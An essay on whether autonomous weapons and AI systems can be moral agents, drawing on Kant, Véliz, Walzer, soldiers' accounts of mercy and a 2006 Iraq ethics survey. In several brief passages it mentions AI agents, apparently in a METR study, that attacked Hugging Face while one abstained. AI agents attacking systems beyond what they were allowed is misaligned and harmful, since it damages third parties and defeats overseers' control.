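When a soldier burns his hand, his pain is a phenomenally conscious state. Self-awareness is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. Suppose the soldier hears over the radio that somebody's torch is giving away the patrol's position. He thinks the man must be a fool, then notices that his own torch is on. He was thinking about himself from the start, but he did not know it until then. A newborn baby can probably feel pain without being able to think of itself as itself.

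Kant's term "apperception" refers to a more specific ability, that of recognising one's perceptions and thoughts as one's own. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he held that "I think" must be able to accompany all of them. Suppose one soldier sees a flash at a window and another hears a shot. Unless they talk, neither can conclude that someone fired from the window. A soldier who sees the flash and hears the shot can conclude this, because both perceptions are his and he can combine them in one judgement.

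Kant's moral agent needs something like apperception, because he has to recognise a maxim as his own to test it and a past act as his own to answer for it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines moral personality as the freedom of a rational being under moral laws. He distinguishes this from the ability to be conscious of one's identity over time, and defines neither in terms of what experience feels like.

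It is uncertain whether a machine could have apperception without phenomenal consciousness. Dieter Schönecker suggests, in his chapter of the volume he edited with Kim, that combining perceptions into a judgement might need only a control unit that need not be self-aware. A drone that merged camera and microphone data to locate a gunman would then think in a thin sense, although nobody inside it was thinking. Schönecker believes that feeling is different, because a pain or a pang of guilt cannot exist unless someone feels it. He therefore bases his case against artificial moral agents on what Kant says about feeling.

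### Kant on moral feeling

Kant has a reputation for distrusting feelings, but in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he describes four that make a person receptive to duty:

- Moral feeling is the pleasure or displeasure of being aware that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty.
- Conscience resembles an inner court, in which a person hears a verdict on what he has done.
- Love of other people supports the duty to help them.
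- Self-respect supports the duty to respect the humanity in oneself.

Kant says people can have a duty to cultivate these feelings but not to acquire them, because a person without them could not grasp that he had any duties. He calls a human being with no moral feeling at all "morally dead". A recruit without moral feeling could memorise the rule against shooting prisoners, but he would not see it as binding on him.

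Schönecker combines this passage with Kant's remark in the *Groundwork* that a person recognises a law as binding on him "with respect". On Schönecker's reading, reason tells the soldier what the moral law demands, for instance that he may not feign surrender. Only the feeling of respect tells him that he is bound by it. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A being that can be tempted to do wrong can grasp that the moral law binds it only through the feeling of respect.
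2. Only a being with phenomenal consciousness can have feelings.
3. Computers have no phenomenal consciousness.
4. Therefore computers cannot grasp that the moral law binds them, and have no practical reason.

Schönecker supports the argument with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. A computer might similarly store every fact about respect, including its effects on behaviour, without knowing what respect is.

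The example supports the second step better than the third. It suggests that a complete physical description leaves out how an experience feels. But a complete physical description of a soldier's brain would leave this out too, and nobody concludes that the soldier has no feelings. So Schönecker needs a separate reason to deny that computers have feelings. He admits that if minds evolved from matter, a computer could in principle develop one, but he considers this very unlikely because even a single living cell is far more complex than a computer. This judgement about probability is much weaker than his claim that practical reason cannot be artificial.

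Another of his arguments does not depend on probability. Kant thought that respect has its source in reason, and that reason is not part of nature. On this view, even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because it is only a physical thing. The argument therefore depends again on Kant's theory of freedom, which gives no test for telling which physical things also have a free and rational side.

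### What respect does

The first step of Schönecker's argument is also open to dispute. *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* replies that, for Kant, people know through reason that the moral law is valid. On this reading, respect is the feeling that this knowledge produces in creatures with desires by humbling their self-regard. If so, a being could know its duty without feeling anything, although it might need some other motive to act on that knowledge.

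Both sides can quote Kant. Ware (2014) points out that Kant insists both that moral motivation must come from a feeling of respect and that acting from respect is simply recognising the law's value and authority. The second claim describes only a role, which a state in a machine might perform by stopping the machine from pursuing a goal once it recognised that the goal was forbidden.

Rueger (2020) argues in *Kant on Feelings, Sensations and the Gap Between Rationality and Morality* that Kant regarded pleasure as an attitude, not a separate sensation. Kant thought that if pleasure were an extra sensation that people always pursued, they would be rational but not moral, and nobody could blame them for seeking only pleasure. This reading makes it somewhat easier to imagine a machine with a counterpart to moral feeling, since attitudes affect what a being does. It does not show that such a counterpart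 would be enough, because an attitude may also have to be conscious. Schönecker can quote Kant's remark that feelings "must be felt, not understood".

Kant's view of God is a greater difficulty for Schönecker. A holy will has no temptations and therefore feels no respect for the moral law, yet Kant regarded it as perfectly rational and good. Moral feeling is then a condition of practical reason only for beings like us, whose desires conflict with their duty. Schönecker answers that a holy being at least has a will, which computers lack, but he concedes that it is hard to explain how such a being acts for the law's sake without feeling.

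An autonomous weapon with only lawful goals would resemble Kant's holy being in having no temptations, though it might have no will either. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like human beings, because they had something like temptations and most of them had nothing that reliably made them follow the rules instead. Kant gives a good reason to think that such machines need something that plays the role of respect, but his texts do not settle whether they must feel it.

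### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) reaches a conclusion like Schönecker's without relying on Kant. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally.

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. It says "ouch" when it stubs its toe, but feels no pain. A moral zombie would likewise keep promises, give to charity, insult people and apologise. Véliz thinks a moral zombie would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble one in a limited way, because they make decisions that help and harm people, such as whom a company hires, but feel nothing.

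Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to govern itself by reasons and be accountable to others, and that both abilities require sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. If a woman tells a moral zombie that it is hurting her by standing on her foot, it will move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. The "values" of an algorithm that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. She adds that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its actions.

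The pacifist example conflates the ability to feel with the ability to question one's goals. A dog feels pain but cannot become a pacifist, so sentience alone does not give a being the ability to question its goals. The agent in the Hugging Face attack stayed out of it, whether or not it could feel anything. Staying out of an attack is much less than renouncing war, but it suggests that a machine might reconsider a course of action even if Véliz is right about its inner life.

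The example of the foot is harder to answer. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that an agent can understand pain without feeling it. It can know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong, and how pain changes behaviour. People rely on such knowledge when they judge that it is wrong to harm an octopus, since nobody knows what an octopus's suffering is like. Semler separates phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a system has when information is available to its memory and reasoning. Semler argues that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but that phenomenal consciousness is only one way of finding out what matters morally.

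Véliz accepts that an agent can understand the badness of a pain it has never felt, as a man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what some pains are like. The disagreement is about whether an agent that had never felt anything could understand why pain is bad. A weapon could know that burns hurt more than bruises, that the pain may last for months and that people will give up a great deal to avoid it. It could use these facts to choose a less cruel method of attack. Véliz would say that it still did not understand why any of them mattered. Semler asks why that understanding must come from experience, but concedes that there are no known cases of moral understanding without consciousness to settle the question.

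### A soldier with no inner life

Suppose a soldier behaves as a good soldier should. He spares the man in the valley who lays down his rifle, refuses an order to shoot prisoners and reports his own mistakes. When he kills a civilian by accident, he explains what went wrong, writes to the family and offers compensation. After he has served for ten years, scientists somehow discover that he has never had a conscious experience.

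Suppose we discovered that a soldier who had fought in a war was never conscious. If only a moral agent may decide to kill, and moral agency requires consciousness, then every shot he fired was wrong, even though a conscious soldier next to him who fired at the same enemies for the same stated reasons did nothing wrong. It is hard to believe that this discovery should change anyone's judgement of his lawful attacks so completely. It would also be strange to say that if he had murdered a prisoner, knowing that it was murder and trying to hide it, he would not have been responsible at all.

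The excuse that sleepwalkers have does not apply to the imaginary soldier. A defender of the consciousness requirement might point out that courts do not usually blame a person for what he does while sleepwalking. But a sleepwalker also cannot reason properly about what he is doing or remember the rules that forbid it, and the imaginary soldier can do both.

Véliz could reply that the example is incoherent, because a soldier without feelings could not care about prisoners and would not behave like this. That may be true of human beings, but then consciousness matters because it produces good conduct, and a machine that behaved the same way without it would be no worse. She could instead insist that the soldier was never responsible, which is consistent but gives up the intuition that made the requirement attractive.

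The example of a soldier without conscious experience shows less about existing weapons. The soldier has every other human ability, while a targeting program may be able to do little except find targets. A critic can say that the soldier is a moral agent and the program is not, but must then name an ability other than conscious experience that the program lacks.

### Armies and states

People already hold some agents responsible without thinking that they are conscious. A state can owe reparations for an invasion after every minister who ordered it has died. An army can deserve blame for breaking a promise to train its soldiers better. Few people think that an army has experiences of its own, beyond those of its soldiers.

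According to one account from international relations theory, an individual, institution or machine is a moral agent only if it can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on its conclusions. An institution meets this standard if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a sense of itself as a unit that lasts over time, a decision procedure that can commit it to a policy some members oppose, and a way to carry the policy out. Most states meet the standard, but a loose coalition does not because it cannot decide anything as a body.

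On this account, a machine falls short because it lacks "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the instructions that people gave it and to act on its own reasons. Its lack of consciousness is not the problem, since states lack consciousness too. The Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, cannot evaluate whether it ought to defend the ship, while a government can reconsider a whole war and change its policy.

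AI agents in 2026 are harder to classify than the Phalanx. They can abandon an instruction, but this is different from revising the values they acquired in training. People cannot freely revise the values they were raised with either, so a supporter of this standard has to say how much revision is enough.

Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary for moral agency can answer that states contain conscious people. Ministers and officers feel the weight of a decision, even if the state does not. Semler acknowledges this and so does not rest the case for non-conscious agents on states. But this answer creates a problem for critics of autonomous weapons, because an army that uses such weapons still has conscious commanders. If conscious members are enough to make the army a moral agent, it remains one when it replaces some riflemen with machines. The critic would have to add that a conscious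 member must make each decision to kill, and the fact that armies are responsible for what they do does not establish that.

The same account partly supports critics. It suggests that human beings find the duty to minimise suffering compelling because they know what pain feels like. An agent that could not suffer might meet every condition of moral agency and still find the duty unpersuasive. This would be a reason not to arm it, but it would not show that the agent lacks moral agency, since human soldiers are sometimes badly motivated and are still moral agents.

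### Moral agents in a functional sense

Agency may also come in degrees. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, places some machines between tools and people. A chess program recognises relevant information, works out which moves the rules allow and picks one that helps it win. It plays much better than its programmers, so they could not choose its moves. Misselhorn calls it an agent, though not a moral one. A machine becomes a moral agent in a functional sense when it can recognise that features of a situation are morally relevant and respond to them appropriately.

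A weapon that held its fire because it identified a man as a civilian would meet this condition. In Kant's terms, it would fall between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. Its restraint would come from processing moral information, unlike the shopkeeper's honesty, which comes from self-interest. But it would not hold fire out of respect for the moral law. Misselhorn says Kant would deny that it was moral in his strict sense, since it has neither a will nor inclinations that could conflict with duty.

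Misselhorn's functional agents also depend on human interpretation. She imagines a chatbot that recognises when somebody is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humans died out and the chatbot kept running, it would stop being a moral agent, because nobody would be left to read the marks on its screen as help. The last human being, however, would still be a moral agent. This makes functional agency a rather weak status, more like a sentence's meaning than a person's character.

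Misselhorn accepts that such machines can act morally in this limited sense, but denies that they are responsible for what they do, because they lack consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about something). She also opposes letting them kill in war. She argues that killing an enemy soldier is at most permissible and never a duty, so someone must choose whether to kill and answer for that choice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted weapons to fire only when they were obliged to, and he based the obligation on military necessity. Misselhorn replies that his design uses five degrees of necessity, but duties do not come in degrees.

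Misselhorn's claim that there is never a duty to kill is doubtful. A soldier guarding a village may have a duty to shoot a man who is about to massacre its inhabitants, if nothing else will stop him. Even when killing is permitted but optional, a commander can choose to kill before he launches the weapon. Her argument requires a responsible person to make that choice, but it does not show that he must make it at the moment the weapon fires.

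### Whether current AI systems are conscious

Véliz judged in 2021 that people were far from creating sentient algorithms. That judgment is too old to settle whether the AI systems of 2026, which can discuss their own supposed feelings at length, are sentient. There is still no generally accepted evidence that any of them is conscious, and no generally accepted test that could rule it out.

Asking a system whether it is conscious is the simplest method and probably the least reliable. Language models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so a model could describe pain movingly whether or not it felt any. Developers can also train a model to affirm or deny that it has feelings. Behaviour in general has a similar weakness as evidence. METR's agents wrote about whether an attack was ethical, which is good evidence that they represented an ethical question, but not that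 considering it felt like anything to them.

Researchers can instead examine how a system works and compare it with scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when the brain makes its content widely available to memory, speech and planning. A suitably designed computer could do this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and its supporters conclude that ordinary computer chips have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Other theories require a living body. Véliz leans this way, noting that a racing heart and sweating skin are part of what human fear is like. The same system could therefore count as conscious under global workspace theory but not under the others.

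More experiments on AI systems may not resolve the disagreement about machine consciousness. Scientists develop theories of consciousness by studying humans, and usually take people's reports of what they saw or felt as evidence of experience. It is unclear whether a machine's reports are reliable evidence too. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, says that nobody has yet produced a complete theory of consciousness, and describes machines as non-conscious "at least for now".

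It is more reasonable to suspect consciousness in a large language model than in a missile that matches radar signals. The targeting software in most weapons has access to little beyond its task. But uncertainty about what consciousness requires makes it unclear how long an objection based on its absence could last. If only living bodies can be conscious, the objection will apply to every electronic weapon. If a global workspace is enough, engineers might remove the objection by building one into a weapon, perhaps without intending to. That weapon might suffer, and an army that sent it to destruction could also be wronging it.

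### Consciousness and the dignity objection

Haiden thinks that many critics of autonomous weapons rely on consciousness when they say that killing by machine violates human dignity. He imagines a weapon that deliberates at length about the value of human life, kills only to protect people and accepts its own destruction to spare an enemy. It takes life more seriously in its decisions than an exhausted soldier might. Haiden concludes that a critic who still objects must be objecting that nothing in the machine experiences what it is doing, since the machine is not unthinking.

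Haiden argues that consciousness also explains why the victim has dignity. He rejects a Kantian alternative that bases dignity on the ability to set ends, because a complex machine with no experiences might have that ability too. He prefers the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's view that other people deserve respect because each has a subjective perspective on his own life and is not merely a character in someone else's.

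A being's dignity does not imply that only another conscious being may kill it. Haiden compares the weapon to a newspaper critic who has no appreciation of music but reviews a piano concert conscientiously. The pianist may feel insulted that the newspaper sent her. He may also be pleased if she has many readers and her review helps his career. Haiden thinks the meaning of killing by machine is similarly unsettled, and that the main arguments fail to show that it always violates dignity.

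The comparison with a music critic probably makes the case against autonomous weapons look stronger than it is, because appreciating music is part of a music critic's job. An artillery officer who shells a map reference is conscious, but he may be thinking about something else, and he knows nothing about the men he kills. His capacity for experience does them no good. If the victims of an autonomous weapon have a complaint that his victims lack, it must be about more than whether the killer is conscious.

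## Empathy

An artillery officer rarely sees the men he kills, but a sniper may watch one for several minutes before he fires. Many critics of autonomous weapons think those minutes matter because the sniper may come to see his target as a fellow human being and let him go. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023) cites Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations and held that a machine's target has no way of "appealing to the humanity of the enemy". On this view, empathy is the capacity that premise 2 of the four-premise argument requires.

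Empathy covers three abilities that do not always go together. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when a soldier winces at a wounded man's screams. Compassion is being moved to help. A skilled interrogator who knows what frightens a prisoner may use it against him, showing cognitive empathy without compassion. A medic who has treated hundreds of casualties may help the next one without sharing his distress.

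Most of the restraint that the rules of war require takes only cognitive empathy, and sometimes little of it. A soldier has to recognise that an enemy is surrendering, but he can spare the man without sharing his fear or caring what happens to him. Taking care with civilians requires more imagination. Frank Richards nearly killed a family in a French cellar who had kept silent out of terror. A soldier who can imagine civilians doing that will wait longer before he throws a bomb. He may wait because he pities them, or only because he takes the rule seriously. Compassion seems necessary only when a soldier spares someone he is allowed to kill.

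### Soldiers who could not shoot

Walzer collects five accounts of such mercy in *Just and Unjust Wars*. In May 1917 the poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother about a lone German who ran towards the British with his head down and his arms stretched out in front. Nobody fired, because "he looked too funny", and the British soon took him prisoner. Robert Graves, another war poet, saw a German taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who was a better shot, and did not stay to watch the sergeant kill the man.

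George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan watched a German wander across the line of fire at sunrise, enjoying the warmth as the British had been, and told one of his men just to scare the German away.

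Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, moved at night to a position overlooking the Austrian trenches. He took aim at a young officer, who then lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He knew it was his duty to fire, but he felt that picking out one man and killing him like that was murder. He asked his corporal whether he would do it, and the corporal also refused.

Lussu and Trevelyan come closest to sharing a feeling with the enemy. Owen's comrades may have felt little more than amusement at the running German. Walzer thinks all of them still saw something true. Soldiers picture the enemy through crude stereotypes, which have some basis while he is trying to kill them, but they see him as a man again when he is bathing or smoking a cigarette.

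Yet Walzer concludes that shooting would have been justified, and that most of these soldiers knew it. The bathing German was still a soldier and did not regain his right to life by undressing. Sparing him would have been an act of kindness, which Walzer compares to going beyond the call of duty, except that the soldier does "less than is permitted" rather than more than morality requires.

An autonomous weapon that shot a man in his bath would do what Graves's sergeant did, and Walzer does not accuse the sergeant of a crime. The man would lose a chance of mercy, but he had no right to it. Leveringhaus thinks this chance is part of what is lost when a machine replaces a soldier. Mercy may also endanger other people. One of Trevelyan's sergeants complained that the German they had let go would tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

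Armies have sometimes turned this kind of mercy into a rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries and pickets except to drive them in. A programmer could give a weapon the same rule, or forbid it to fire on anyone undressed. Walzer explains that such arrangements have never lasted because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, so the weaker side refuses to accept them. Enemy soldiers could also exploit a fixed rule by undressing before they crossed open ground, whereas they could not count on a human soldier to spare them as Orwell did.

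### Did most soldiers refuse to fire?

How much is lost without human mercy depends partly on how common it is. Orwell wrote that such incidents happen "all the time in wars", and Walzer wonders what evidence he had. S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, seemed to have some evidence. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he reported that on average no more than about 15 per cent of American infantrymen had fired at the enemy during an engagement in the Second World War, and no more than a quarter in the best companies. He said he learned this by interviewing units soon after they fought. According to Walzer, Marshall thought the main cause was an inhibition against hurting people that the men had acquired in civilian life.

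In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a former army officer, built on Marshall's claim. He argued that most people have a deep resistance to killing, and that armies later overcame it by training recruits to shoot quickly at man-shaped targets.

The historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no statistics to support his figure. John Westover, who had accompanied Marshall on many of the interviews, could not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall's defenders point out that other officers also complained that their men fired too little. Marshall may have guessed the number but been right that too few men fired.

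Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of empathy. A soldier may hold his fire because he is frightened, cannot see a target or does not want to give away his position. Walzer notes that the five soldiers in his examples were not habitual non-firers and could give reasons for holding back, which Marshall's men rarely could. If Grossman is right about training, armies already work hard to remove the reluctance that critics expect human soldiers to feel when deciding whether to kill.

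### Reading a man through a rifle scope

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology, told the podcast 80,000 Hours about a decision that depended on judging a stranger correctly. He was one of three men patrolling a ridge in Afghanistan when an Afghan man came towards them. The man might have been a goatherd, or a scout with a radio under his cloak. Scharre's unit had already met someone who herded goats as cover while reporting the unit's position.

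Scharre lost sight of the man, then moved and saw his back below through a crack in the rocks. The man was talking, but Scharre could not understand him or tell whether anyone was listening. Scharre got into position with his sniper rifle, ready to fire if he saw a weapon or other fighters. Then the man started singing. Scharre relaxed at once, because a scout was unlikely to sing his report over the radio. He watched for a little longer and left.

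Orwell spared an enemy, but Scharre decided that the man in front of him was not one. If Scharre had fired, he would probably have killed a civilian. He himself draws a lesson about judgement, not compassion. He had asked himself whether it would be strange for a scout to sing, and he doubts that a machine would pick up on that. He used cognitive empathy to apply the rule of discrimination, and this is the kind of empathy that engineers have the best prospect of reproducing.

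Language models already do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In a typical question, the model reads about a situation and chooses what somebody is feeling, or how best to deal with the emotion. The models chose the correct answer 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people who had taken the tests in earlier studies.

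In *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions*, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues (2025) instead showed three models photographs of people posing different expressions. The two better models matched or beat human viewers overall, but the models often misread fear. That would be a serious weakness in a weapon that had to recognise a terrified man trying to surrender.

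Scharre's problem was harder than either test. He could not see the man's face and had only his back and the sound of his voice to go on. A written question would also have singled out the singing for him, as the written tests of moral judgement single out the relevant details. Newer models may score higher, but even a perfect score on posed photographs would not show that a weapon could interpret a stranger on a mountainside, especially one trying to deceive it.

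No score on tests of emotion recognition is evidence of compassion, because an interrogator can be skilled at reading emotions without being compassionate. A weapon that recognised terror could use that information to hold its fire or to find the men least likely to shoot back, depending on what its designers chose. Whether it could also share the terror depends on whether feeling requires consciousness.

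### Kant on sympathy

Kant gives little support to the view that a moral agent must share other people's feelings, and not only recognise them. The *Groundwork* describes a man to whom nature has given little sympathy. He bears his own troubles patiently and expects others to do the same. Kant says that if this man helps people anyway, because he ought to, he shows a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

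Kant chose the example of the cold man to show someone acting only from a sense of duty, not to recommend coldness. The man is plainly a moral agent, so sympathy cannot be a condition of moral agency. Kant does count love of other people among the feelings that make a person receptive to duty, but he says that the command to love one's neighbour means doing good to him first, and that the love will follow.

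The *Metaphysics of Morals* gives sympathy a larger role. Kant distinguishes free sympathy, in which a person guided by reason chooses to share in what others feel, from unfree sympathy, which spreads between people like warmth or a contagious disease. He thinks only free sympathy can be a duty. If a friend is in pain and I cannot help him, letting his pain infect me means two people suffer instead of one, and nobody can have a duty to increase the suffering in the world.

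Kant nevertheless holds that people have an indirect duty to cultivate their compassionate feelings, because compassion can move them to act when the thought of duty alone might not. He says they should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where the poor live just to spare themselves distress. The duty is indirect because sympathy is a means to acting well. If a machine reliably spared prisoners without sympathy, Kant's argument would give its makers no reason to add it.

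Kant's advice not to avoid sickrooms is more relevant to the people who send the machine. A commander who chose autonomous weapons so that neither he nor his men would have to see whom they killed would be like someone who stays away from the sickroom. The same would be true if he chose artillery for that reason, and in either case he could make himself look at the results afterwards.

### Anger, fear and the 2006 survey

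Soldiers also bring anger and fear to war, and those feelings can get civilians killed. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. A robot would not want revenge for a dead friend or need to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect, but he thinks they could still reduce civilian deaths if they behaved better than people.

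Arkin and others often support this case with a US Army survey, notes *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?*, on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. An army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in the late summer and autumn of 2006, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). It was the fourth survey of the mental health of American troops there and the first to ask about ethics. The team concentrated on units that had seen the most combat, the Associated Press (2007) reported. The campaign group Human Rights First and an American newspaper, the Sun Journal, published some of the answers.

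| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather important information | 36% | 39% |

About a third of the troops said they had insulted or cursed at civilians. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. Fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants as soldiers with low levels. Harben reports a similar difference for soldiers who had been through heavy combat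 and for those who showed signs of a mental health problem.

These results are good evidence that many soldiers in units that saw heavy fighting had little respect for civilians. They do not describe American troops in general, because of how the team chose the units. The 10 per cent figure combines hitting civilians with damaging property, and it leaves out unlawful killings, which Arkin most wants to prevent. Heavy fighting may have made soldiers both angrier and more violent, so the survey does not show how much of the mistreatment was due to anger. It also does not show how a robot would have behaved in the same situations.

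The answers about torture also show that feeling for one's friends can make cruelty to strangers easier to accept. More of the troops would allow torture to save a comrade than to gather information. Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, asked people to bear in mind that the troops "have been seeing their friends injured", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. So a soldier with more empathy will not necessarily treat the enemy better. A machine without feelings would not try to avenge friends, but it also would not hesitate to shoot a man holding up his trousers.

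### Killing without anger

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage causes atrocities but object that people have also committed some of the worst ones coldly. They are concerned with violence organised around classification, calculation and efficiency. In the Boer War, British columns swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Nazi camp guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles on their uniforms. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former car executive, relied heavily on numbers such as the body count, which gave units a reason to kill anyone who might be an enemy. Renic and Schwarz regard genocide as the extreme end of a range of such violence and do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to it.

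One argument against letting machines decide to kill is that systematic killing does two kinds of damage. First, it devalues the targets, because people whom the system has miscategorized have little chance to show the mistake. Image-recognition software, for example, treats a picture as an array of numbers and calculates how likely the pattern is to belong to the class "enemy". Nothing else about the person affects the result unless the software has a category for it.

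Systematic killing also erodes the moral agency of the people who carry it out. Here Renic and Schwarz use the work of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who described three processes in 1973:

- Authorisation occurs when someone in charge approves the violence, so that the people who commit it no longer feel that the choice is theirs.
- Routinisation breaks the work into small technical tasks, which leaves few occasions for anyone to ask whether it is right.
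- Dehumanisation strips the victims of their human status, and over time it dulls the people who harm them.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three. Operators tend to trust a computer that seems more rational than they are, and they may have only seconds to object. The American drone programme, in which human pilots fired the missiles, already showed some of these effects. An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama later said the programme could create "the illusion that it is not war".

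But humans did the killing in all of these examples, and their capacity for empathy did not prevent it. The body count was a bad goal for soldiers and would be equally bad for machines. If commanders gave a weapon a narrow and accurate definition of the enemy, these cases would provide much less reason to fear it.

Renic and Schwarz have a better argument when the definition is too broad. Many American soldiers in Vietnam treated anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. A soldier who saw a farmer rather than a guerrilla could let him go, as Orwell let the man with the trousers go, though the farmer, unlike Orwell's man, would be a civilian with a right to live. A machine with the same definition would apply it every time. Human empathy is therefore most valuable when an army's policy is at its worst, although Vietnam also shows how often empathy fails.

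That empathy can survive distance. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. The Past's *War Classics*, a review of Walzer's book, raises the question of how an operator in Ukraine feels on seeing a soldier's last moment of terror after a drone has chased him down. That operator may see his target more clearly than Graves saw the bather. Mercy remains possible at long range as long as someone is watching and has time to change his mind.

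Scharre gives an example of how soldiers' refusal to fire can matter far more than a single act of mercy. Some dictatorships have fallen because troops would not shoot at protesters who included their own families and neighbours. He suggests that with enough autonomous weapons, the governments of the Eastern bloc might not have fallen in 1989. But soldiers feel this sympathy most readily for their own people, so the example is a strong reason to keep such weapons from a government that might turn them on its citizens, but a weaker reason not to use them against a foreign army.

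## Remorse

Empathy may stop a soldier from firing, whereas remorse comes afterwards. Some critics of autonomous weapons think that a being incapable of remorse should not decide to kill, because it could never feel the weight of what it had done. Much of this argument comes from Walzer, who thinks that leaders must sometimes do wrong for good reasons and then live with the guilt.

### Regret, remorse and shame

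Suppose a mortar shell hits a farmhouse and kills a child. A minister who reads the report regrets the death, meaning he wishes it had not happened. If the gunner skipped a safety check that would have prevented it, he may feel remorse, which is pain at a wrong he himself has done. Another man in the unit, who was asleep at the time, has nothing to feel remorse for, but he may be ashamed of belonging to such a unit. Shame is about what a person is, or how he appears to others, more than what he did.

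The gunner may also have done everything correctly and fired a faulty shell. He will probably still feel worse than the minister, because he fired it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". His example is a lorry driver who, driving carefully, kills a child who runs into the road. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes agent-regret as distress at the bad results of an act for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. The driver is not guilty of anything, but most people would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Walzer's argument, however, is about people who are guilty.

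### Dirty hands

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He travels to the colony to negotiate and learns that bombs rebels have hidden in apartment buildings will explode within twenty-four hours. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician has always believed that torture is wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

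Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing but is also guilty of a moral crime, which is what he means by dirty hands. The politician must believe that he is guilty, not just feel bad. Walzer calls the politician's willingness to bear the guilt "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics. It distinguishes him from someone who is only moral, who would have refused to give the order, and from someone who is only a politician, who would pretend that his hands were clean.

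Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can say that if torture was the best choice, the politician did nothing wrong. Some add that guilt is still useful, because it stops people from breaking good rules too easily. Walzer replies that people are unlikely to keep feeling guilty once they accept that they are innocent and that their guilt is merely useful. He also objects that this theory encourages innocent people to suffer.

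Walzer illustrates the point with firing squads, in which some of the men traditionally receive blanks so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is justified, he welcomes the trick because it spares innocent men a painful feeling. But one of them might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part anyway for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, his belief was not morally serious.

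Walzer does not think private suffering is enough to atone for wrongdoing. The sociologist Max Weber admired the statesman who does terrible things and suffers for it inwardly, but Walzer points out that such a man decides for himself how much to suffer, and may be a hypocrite. Walzer prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for a political cause and then accept execution. Politicians are seldom executed for what they do, so Walzer wants their fellow citizens to find some other way to punish them.

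### Arthur Harris

Walzer returned to this problem in *Just and Unjust Wars*, where he discussed Arthur Harris, who directed the bombing of German cities as head of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command from February 1942. Most of this bombing took place after the supreme emergency had passed, so Walzer thinks it was simply a crime. But he believes British leaders saw it as a case of dirty hands, and that this explains how they treated Harris afterwards. They gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to him, and he left resentfully for Rhodesia. A plaque in Westminster Abbey named the dead of Fighter Command, but the bomber crews had none, although they had suffered far heavier losses.

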